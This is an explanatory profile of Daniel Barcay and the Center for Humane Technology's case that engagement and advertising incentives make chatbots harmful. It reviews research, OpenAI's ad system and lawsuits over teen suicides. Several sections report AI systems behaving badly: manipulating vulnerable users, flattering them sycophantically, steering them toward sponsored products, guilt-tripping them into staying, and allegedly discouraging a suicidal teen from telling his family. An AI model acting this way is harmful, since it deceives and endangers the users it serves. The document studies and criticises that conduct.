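# Daniel Barcay on AI harms and governance

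## Who Daniel Barcay is and what he took from social media

Daniel Barcay is a technologist who led the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) from early 2024 until February 2026. CHT is a US nonprofit that campaigns to change the incentives behind social media and AI. Barcay also co-hosted its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. His central claim is that AI products become harmful mostly because of how their makers earn money, and seldom because anyone wants to hurt users. He therefore thinks law and public pressure should change what is profitable before the companies settle into their habits. He bases this on the history of social media, so his argument depends heavily on whether he has that history right.

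Barcay started as a software engineer at Google, where he helped build Google Earth and Latitude, a location-sharing service, and did some machine learning research. He then became chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, an investment firm, where he worked on models to predict world markets, and later a product vice president at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth daily by satellite. His CHT biography page, *Daniel Barcay*, also lists a research fellowship in Antikythera, a program on the philosophy and politics of computing at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. He therefore knew from the inside how companies build and sell very large products, but none of these jobs was at a social media company, and his account of that industry is close to the one his colleagues at CHT had been giving for years.

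The Org's *Daniel Barcay*, an entry in a staff directory, puts his start at CHT in March 2024. On February 2, 2026, CHT announced that Julie Guirado would succeed him and that he would become a senior fellow. Guirado had been chief operating officer, and CHT's *Julie Guirado* gives her title as executive director. (CHT has also left the old title on Barcay's biography page, which has probably misled a few people.)

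He kept co-hosting for a while after the handover. He and Tristan Harris, CHT's co-founder, opened CHT's *The Race to Build God* (2026), released on February 19, with a recap of the World Economic Forum in Davos. They also interviewed the AI researcher David Dalrymple in CHT's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* (2026), released on April 16. Barcay has probably stopped hosting. CHT's show notes from June 18 to November 12 don't mention him, and by November CHT's page for *Your Undivided Attention* named only Harris and Aza Raskin as co-hosts.

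### The organization he took over

Harris was a design ethicist at Google when he began warning that companies were designing products to capture and hold attention. He founded CHT in 2018 with Raskin and others. Raskin had invented the infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material so that a reader never reaches the bottom of the page, and he later testified in New Mexico's child-safety trial of Meta, as Utopias' *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* recounts. CHT reached a mass audience in 2020 through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary it worked on with the filmmakers. According to Project Liberty's *AI’s shift to the intimacy economy* (2025), 100 million people in 189 countries saw it.

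CHT's turn to AI came before Barcay, and he inherited its analogy between AI and social media. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that CHT put online on April 5, 2023, Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. They meant the ranking systems that pick what each person sees next, which are a narrow kind of AI, and they thought this contact had gone badly for humanity. Chatbots and image generators were the second contact. CHT's staff were drawing the same parallel in policy debates. CHT's *Press & Media* includes a May 2023 article, with its policy staffer Camille Carlton, headed "To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform."

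Under him, the emphasis moved from AI in general toward particular products and legal remedies. The episode list of Harris and Raskin's *Your Undivided Attention* reflects the shift fairly well. In September 2024, CHT's policy director, Casey Mock, proposed on the show that AI companies be liable for the harm their products do. In October and November, two episodes covered Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of talking with a companion chatbot (one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant), and his mother's lawsuit against its maker, Character.AI. Two episodes on companion chatbots followed in May 2025. That spring the show also looked at older industries. The historian Naomi Oreskes described how tobacco and fossil fuel companies manufactured doubt about their products, and the lawyer Rob Bilott discussed his decades of fighting chemical companies. Barcay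 himself interviewed the AI critic Gary Marcus and, with Harris, two experts on the tech lobby.

Barcay deserves only some of the credit for this. Carlton and Mock were already working on state AI bills in January 2024, and the Setzer lawsuit would have drawn CHT's attention under any director. Still, by October 2025 CHT had supported three prominent lawsuits over chatbots, and product liability (the law that holds companies responsible for injuries from defective products) had become one of the two remedies Barcay proposed when interviewers asked for solutions.

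### The argument from social media

Two words carry most of the weight. Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. Companies measure it closely: daily visits, minutes per visit, clicks, replies. An incentive, as Barcay and CHT use the word, is whatever a company gains by behaving one way and loses by behaving another, whatever the people inside it would prefer. Put in order, the argument runs:

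1. Advertisers paid social media companies for access to people's attention. More engagement meant more ads and more revenue.
2. The companies built ranking systems that learned from each user's behavior what would keep that user on the app, and then supplied more of it. No executive had to decide in favor of outrage. If angry posts held people longest, the system learned to show angry posts.
3. Harm followed. Project Liberty's list is profit from outrage, polarization into echo chambers, and addiction. (The list is the newsletter's wording, not a quotation from Barcay.)
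4. Lawmakers moved late, after the products had become part of ordinary life and the business model was hard to dislodge.

This explanation is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. It also explains why good intentions inside a company might not help much, since a firm that gives up engagement loses money to one that doesn't. If the fault lies in what is profitable, reformers need to change that, and replacing a chief executive or publishing a code of ethics will do little.

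Barcay finds the same pattern in small features of chatbots. Many chatbots end an answer with a question, such as what the user thinks about the topic. In the April 2026 conversation with Dalrymple, *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself*, Barcay called this, in a sense, a hack to keep people engaging with the product. Harris called it "chatbait." A closing question can be useful, and its presence doesn't prove that anybody tuned it for engagement. Barcay argues that a company that benefits from longer conversations has little reason to find out whether these questions help users or just keep them engaged.

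### Does the history hold up?

Researchers have tested several links of this chain separately, and the results are uneven.

The link between engagement and hostile content looks solid. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking system showed people with what they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking system amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the system picked for them. This comes close to showing directly that a ranking system built for engagement can fail its users.

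It is much less clear whether any of this polarized whole countries. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent substantially less time on the platforms, as the argument predicts. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, including how polarized they were on the issues and how warmly they felt toward the other party. Three months is short, and the participants' friends and the news media carried on as before, so the experiment can't rule out a slow effect on society as a whole. But if the feed were the main cause of polarization, the experiment should have found some change.

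A later experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or less content that expressed partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes shifted their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The order of a feed can therefore change how people feel about the other party, but the effect is modest. The experimenters also changed one kind of content directly and did not test whether engagement ranking produced today's divisions.

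The evidence on teenagers is even more contested. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers also questioned the evidence in a 2024 review of a book by Jonathan Haidt, who blames phones and social media for a crisis in teenage mental health and who appeared on panels with CHT at Davos. She wrote that most of the data are correlations and that unhappy teenagers may simply go online more.

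On the other side, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, avoided the correlation problem by using Facebook's gradual rollout to US colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that were still waiting for it. Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived, most clearly in the case of depression. This is strong evidence of harm, though the students were a little older than the children most of the public debate is about. It also complicates Barcay's account, because Facebook had no feed ranked by predicted engagement at the time. The three economists attribute the damage largely to students comparing themselves unfavorably with others. If they are right, part of the harm came from the product's basic idea, and a different source of revenue might not have prevented it.

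The first half of the argument is therefore better supported than the second. Companies did earn money from engagement, and their systems did learn to increase it, sometimes against users' stated wishes. The harms are real in some cases, but they are smaller on average and have more varied causes than a viewer of *The Social Dilemma* would think. An average can hide severe harm to a few people, which matters a good deal for the chatbot cases, where the worst outcomes are deaths. But an argument about such harm has to rest on those cases and what caused them, because what happened with social media doesn't prove it.

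### Critics, and what CHT answers

Some critics object more to CHT's alarmist tone than to its evidence. Steven Levy covered *The AI Dilemma* for Wired in March 2023 under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic" and suspected that the talk of human extinction was meant to alarm the audience. CHT includes the article in its press list. The historian Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for a related fault: criticism that accepts the industry's boasts about the power of its products but calls that power bad instead of good. CHT invites the charge with titles like "Will Human-Like AI Hijack Human Psychology?" The harshest criticism comes from Futures Garden's *Center for Humane Technology*, an anonymous primer that accuses CHT of using the emotional overwhelm and personified technology that Harris once condemned in Silicon Valley. An unsigned page deserves little weight as testimony,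 but readers can easily check the accusation against what CHT publishes.

The record on personifying technology is mixed, though Barcay's part in it is fairly good. In the Dalrymple episode, he told listeners that people who believe they have discovered a chatbot's true personality have only steered it through their own conversation. Harris broke in to say that "emergent and unplanned is not the same thing as conscious and intentional." But the same episode opens with Harris picturing Dalrymple as Sigmund Freud, with a giant digital brain on the couch.

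CHT responds to the criticism that it exaggerates by correcting the details and keeping its thesis. In its notes to the February 2026 Davos episode, CHT conceded that the discussion had referred to eight-year-olds when the reported tests of Meta's chatbots involved researchers posing as 13-year-olds, and that Harris's figure for AI safety funding, about $150 million, was "not strictly verifiable." It maintained that the fundamental concern stood. These corrections are honest, but far fewer people read show notes than hear the original claim. Humane Evals, CHT's program to measure what AI does to the people who use it, may be a better answer. Most of that measuring for social media happened after the products had spread.

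### "It was happening again"

Barcay compared social media with AI most plainly in the October 2025 interview with Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their own data. CHT belongs to Project Liberty's alliance, so the interviewer was friendly. The newsletter cited the Arab Spring and Barack Obama's 2011 Twitter town hall as examples of the early hopes for social media. "With AI, we had this feeling of it was happening again," Barcay said. The optimism worried him because optimism about social media had kept people from looking at how the companies made their money.

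He also put a time limit on the problem. Project Liberty's newsletter of October 28, 2025 paraphrased him as saying that the incentives and business models around chatbots and AI agents would stay "malleable" for another 12 to 18 months. Only "malleable" is a direct quotation. The newsletter gives no calculation for the estimate, so it is best taken as an experienced product manager's guess. By that estimate, the window closes between late October 2026 and late April 2027, and the earlier date has already passed.

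Social media gives some reason to doubt that the window for regulation ever closes completely. In *The Race to Build God*, Harris reported that France was working on a social media ban for children under 15 and that Spain's prime minister had announced one for those under 16. Both came long after the products had become entrenched. But these measures only keep children off the products and leave the advertising model unchanged for everyone else, which is roughly what Barcay's argument would predict of late regulation.

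It is hard to say what would count as the AI window closing. In September 2026, eleven months into Barcay's window, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI research, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call. CHT titled its episode on this "The Most Hopeful (And Concerning) Moment Yet in AI." A lot was clearly still open to negotiation, but the negotiation was about how fast companies should build more powerful systems. Barcay had said that the way chatbots make money was malleable, and a slowdown in research could leave that business model unchanged.

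Barcay drew optimism from the short deadline, because people can still shape a technology before it becomes entrenched. He told Project Liberty that there was no single solution and named public understanding and legal liability as the two areas where CHT was pushing. He thought public understanding, at least, was improving. At Davos in 2025, he had felt he was "swimming upstream" against empty promises about AI. A year later, he said, more people there were ready to listen because they could feel AI already changing the world.

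## What advertising and the pursuit of attachment do to chatbots

A month after the Project Liberty interview, Barcay applied his argument to advertising, which chatbot makers were just starting to adopt. *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, which Tech Policy Press published on November 26, 2025, opens with a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress in her first job interview. The chatbot tells her to think first about her clothes. That may be sound advice, but the chatbot may also have given it because fashion retailers bring in more ad revenue than career counselors do, and she has no way to tell.

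Barcay calls the competition among AI companies to know the most about each user the "race for context." A chatbot is more useful if it knows a person's goals, temperament and worries, so he expects the winner to be the product that "just gets you." But a manipulator needs the same knowledge. "The caring therapist and the skilled con artist draw from the same toolkit," he writes. That is hard to dispute, but whether this knowledge helps or harms the user depends on what the company trains the model to do with it, so the essay's argument depends mostly on its claim about training.

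### How a reward for revenue changes an answer

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If ad revenue counts toward the reward, Barcay argues, the model will find ways to influence people that no engineer designed. His interview example shows how this could happen. The numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Ad revenue | Reward |
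|---|---|---|---|
| Practice likely questions | 8 | 1 cent | 8.1 |
| Think about your clothes | 8 | 5 cents | 8.5 |

The company has set the reward at helpfulness plus a tenth of a point for each cent of revenue. At the start the model gives each answer half the time, for an average reward of 8.3. Each round of training makes the answer with the above-average reward more likely. Under a standard update rule (a policy gradient with a step size of 1), the model gives the clothes answer 55% of the time after one round, 84% after ten and 97% after fifty.

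Nobody told the model to talk about clothes. The job seeker gets an answer as helpful as before, so her ratings won't reveal the change. Because revenue counts toward the reward, training would favor the clothes answer even if it were less helpful, as long as the gap stayed below 0.4 points. Without revenue in the reward, the two answers would score the same and training would favor neither.

The closest experiment gives this modest support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write competing sales pitches for real products. Simulated shoppers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. When the training also used the shoppers' stated reasons, pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama and from 0.91% to 1.27% for Qwen, though Qwen's sales barely improved. The training did not reward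 lying as such. But the increases are small, and the pattern isn't uniform. When the task was to write popular social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen and fell in Llama.

Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues came nearer to what Barcay fears in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were easy to manipulate, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked only average behavior would probably miss the manipulation.

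A company can also get biased advice from a chatbot through instructions alone, without any special training. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with an instruction that encouraged them to favor sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. Barcay described this kind of use of context, though here it partly protected poorer users.

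Users do have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But a user has to suspect something before thinking to make the request.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI has built a milder form of advertising than Barcay described. Seven weeks after his essay, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimize for time spent in the product. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began the test on February 9 with logged-in US adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers.

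ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on August 31. By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects and presents ads. One language model reads the conversation and proposes ads, an auction sets placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the reply. These steps run separately from the system that writes the answer. If OpenAI also keeps ad revenue out of the reward used to train that system, as its promises imply, the training in the interview example doesn't happen. As far as outsiders can tell, then,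 the hidden steering Barcay describes has not appeared in the largest chatbot.

He was closer to right about context. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads, though users can turn this off. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that a business sponsors and a user can talk to after clicking an ad. The company began testing them in September 2026. The user chooses to talk to the agent and knows who is paying for it. Still, the business has good reason to want the agent rewarded for sales, so if Barcay's mechanism appears in ChatGPT, it may well appear in these agents first.

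His theory also predicts that as ad revenue grows, OpenAI will face pressure to let ads influence its models' answers. Outsiders can't check this, because only OpenAI knows what it rewards its models for.

### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested hidden steering on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. They measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

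| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

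People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search engine, with no significant difference between the two. They chose them far more often when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the drop when labels were added could have been chance. The models praised sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Barcay had warned about this kind of slanted emphasis. OpenAI's labelled ads below the answer look more like the neutral chatbot than the persuasive one, which is somewhat reassuring.

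The experiment covered one session and one cheap product. Participants were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar whether or not the chatbot had steered them. The sponsored books were random picks from close matches to the request, so steering did people little harm. Steering toward other products could do much more. When Wu and colleagues made a predatory lender the sponsor, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71% of trials.

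Barcay asks for rules that go beyond ad labels, and the evidence mostly supports him. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested older models that worked ads into their answers. About half of the participants who were asked about a "sponsored" icon had not noticed it. A more informative notice may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on policy questions, and 79% of those who got the notice remembered it. This finding is also relevant to Barcay's proposal that companies disclose what signals they optimize their systems for. A notice that a chatbot earns money from the user's choice would tell people more than a tag on a product.

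### The case for advertising

Barcay writes that the benefits of steering a conversation toward revenue "come literally at the expense of the user." *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that advertising helps users by moving part of AI's cost to businesses. Four tech companies alone are on track to spend more than $600 billion on infrastructure in a year. R Street says restricting advertising would lead to higher paywalls and hurt people with little money the most. R Street would instead let companies compete with different business models and see which ones consumers prefer.

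R Street is right about access, and Barcay doesn't say in his essay who would pay instead. But R Street's argument works best for ads that people can see. Consumers can't choose between business models based on steering they don't notice, and R Street does not discuss ads hidden inside advice. The two positions are also less opposed than they sound, because Barcay's remaining remedy is to preserve some AI assistance that serves users instead of advertisers, which is compatible with labelled ads elsewhere. OpenAI already makes a real concession by letting free users refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, though the people who most need the free tier can then use it less.

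### From attention to affection

Chatbot companies would have an incentive to keep their users even without ads. Pattie Maes, who studies human-computer interaction at MIT, made this point when Barcay interviewed her and her colleague Pat Pataranutaporn for CHT's May 2025 episode *Echo Chambers of One*. Maes said that even a company that relies on subscriptions gains from a chatbot that remembers its users, because they won't want to start again with a rival. Barcay told them that the race for attention had become a race for "our affection and even our intimacy." Users who are attached to a chatbot come back, which is profitable for the company whether it sells ads or subscriptions.

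He thought this could happen without anyone planning it, as with social media, because models can learn it in training. A model trained to continue text from the internet plays along with whoever is talking to it. Training on human approval then rewards it for pleasing people, which leads to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Maes feared that sycophancy would produce "bubbles of one," in which a person and an agreeable chatbot drift toward a worldview that nobody else shares.

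Such an accident had happened only weeks before, in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is a very clear example of the unintended learning Barcay described, but a weaker example of bad incentives, since OpenAI gave up a version that many users had rated well.

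Barcay went further in the episode, saying that developers train models on how many milliseconds a person keeps engaging. There is good public evidence of this for companion chatbots but not for the big general ones, and OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert, Raina and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would keep people talking on the companion app Chai, then used it to choose among candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer.

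### What people want to want

In the episode, Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which a chatbot that asked questions helped people judge false arguments better than one that always supplied the correct answer. Barcay responded that he wants to want to fall asleep reading deep textbooks, but seems to want to scroll YouTube. He wondered how a chatbot that asks questions could outcompete one that is simply pleasant.

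Later research suggests he was right to worry. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

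Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found something similar outside the laboratory. For *Who's in Charge?* they searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A company that trains its chatbot on user ratings would therefore encourage such conversations.

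### Loneliness and dependence

Maes and Pataranutaporn had worked with OpenAI on two of the first large studies of attachment. In one, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of about 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Maes told Barcay that only a very small percentage of users talked to ChatGPT as a lover or closest friend, though she expected far more on services built for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI.

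The other was a four-week experiment with 981 people, which Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people. This can't settle the cause, because the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Maes herself said, "It may go both ways." The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

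There is better evidence that some companies exploit attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to delay the user's departure with guilt, a tempting hint or some other tactic. In the paper's experiments, such tactics kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

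Chatbots can also help people. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, at least in the short run. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users with depression, well beyond the change in a waiting-list group. But clinicians had designed Therabot for treatment and staff monitored its messages, so the result is weak evidence about a product built to hold attention. It fits the point Barcay and his guests kept returning to, that a chatbot's effects depend a good deal on its design.

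### Delusions

The evidence is thinnest on "AI psychosis," the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. The number is alarming, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide, so any product this popular will have many users with psychosis even if it harms none of them.

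*“You’re Not Crazy”* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because clinicians rarely ask about chatbots. The records also can't show how those patients would have fared without chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly worsen a delusion that has already begun, but it is still unknown whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

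In the May 2025 episode, Barcay spoke of the "mind games" a person can get into with a sycophantic model and feared that people would get "sucked into that world," but he did not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. He called Sewell Setzer's death the "absolute worst case scenario" of emotional dependence.

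## Lawsuits and the case for product liability

Besides public understanding, Barcay favored legal liability as a remedy. "The market manages risk when harms appear on balance sheets," he told Project Liberty in October 2025, and he thought AI companies were far from that point. If a chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking, the company collects the subscription fee, while the family bears the losses if the teenager comes to harm. Liability would make the company pay for part of those losses.

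### What changes if a chatbot is a product

A client who sues an accountant or architect over a service usually has to show that the professional was careless. Someone hurt by a product can sue over a defect in the product itself. In a chatbot case, the defect would usually be a design defect, meaning a flaw in the plan that every copy shares, or a failure to warn of a danger that users wouldn't notice.

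In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey explains what claimants must prove. For a design defect, most courts ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and some expect the claimant to point to a safer design that would have kept the benefits. For a failure to warn, the claimant must show that a reasonable company would have given a warning and that the warning would have prevented the injury. Either way, the claimant must also prove that the defect caused the harm.

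Treating a chatbot as a product helps claimants less than supporters sometimes suggest, because weighing its risks against its benefits is close to asking whether the company was careless. The main advantage is that a jury can compare the chatbot with a safer one without working out who decided what inside the company. An essay in Lawfare calls this a weakness because it draws attention away from the people who made the decisions. Claimants tend to sue for both product liability and negligence rather than choose between them.

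Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. One federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide after readers became severely ill, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey thinks the physical form of information is a poor test. She would ask whether a company mass-produces something that exposes many people to the same danger, and who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Under her approach, ChatGPT looks like a product, while a model tuned for a single law firm might be a service.

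### What liability does to a company's sums

Suppose a companion app could add a feature that recognizes a user in crisis and stops the role-play. In this invented example, the feature costs $20 million a year, mostly in lost engagement, and reduces serious injuries from eight a year to two. Courts value each injury at $10 million.

| Legal situation | Yearly cost without the feature | Yearly cost with the feature |
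|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million |
| Every injured user wins damages | $80 million | $40 million |
| One injured user in four wins damages | $20 million | $25 million |

The feature costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of harm, so society should want it. Without liability, the company saves $20 million by leaving it out. If every injured user wins damages, the company saves $40 million by adding it. Liability therefore gives the company a financial reason to add the feature only if more than one in three injured users win.

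Liability also applies to competitors, so a careless rival would lose much of the advantage it gains when a more careful company gives up engagement.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The following account of Sewell Setzer's death comes from his mother, Megan Garcia. Nobody has proved it in court, but the judge had to accept it as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead.

Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he came to feel he was in love with one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found the phone five days later and told the chatbot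 he would come home to it, and the chatbot encouraged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed chatbot technology. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She objected that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

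In an order filed on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let every claim proceed except the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app." In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

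The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained how the output resembled video games and other protected media.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman found this clearly wrong, because strings of words are speech by definition. FIRE (2025), a free speech group, argued in a brief that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and that its output reflects those choices. Goldman also rejected the distinction between an app and the ideas in it, since nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it does.

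He is right about part of Garcia's list, since a chatbot's stutter exists only in its words. But a lawyer can describe a defect such as a missing age check or report button without quoting any messages, so Conway's distinction has some use. Goldman answered that the First Amendment forbids governments from requiring age checks online. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, so the prohibition is at least not absolute.

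No higher court ruled on these questions, because the defendants agreed to settle on January 7, 2026. ABC 17 News reported that they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. That leaves one trial judge's ruling on unproven facts, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

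CHT's *Litigation Case Study* somewhat overstates the ruling when it says the decision "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. Conway only let Garcia gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, and she allowed them to raise their objection again afterwards.

CHT was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. It researched the app's design, taught the lawyers how the technology worked, and helped shape the public argument that a race for market dominance had led to dangerous design. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, wrote in Tech Policy Press that she was a technical expert on both this case and the later one against OpenAI. Barcay led CHT at the time, but neither CHT nor the lawyers credit him with any personal part in the legal work. Tristan Harris, rather than Barcay, hosted *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*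 (2024), a CHT podcast episode with Carlton and one of Garcia's lawyers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework, whereas Character.AI sold companionship. The case is therefore relevant to Barcay's broader claim that the pursuit of attachment affects general chatbots too.

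The Raines allege that Adam confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT over several months and that it discouraged him from telling his family. CBS News reported their count of 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to him, which CHT says is six times as often as he mentioned it. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. They blame ChatGPT's memory, its human manner, its follow-up questions and its sycophancy. According to Fortune (2025), they accuse OpenAI of putting engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety. Their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project expect to show that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o over its safety team's objections.

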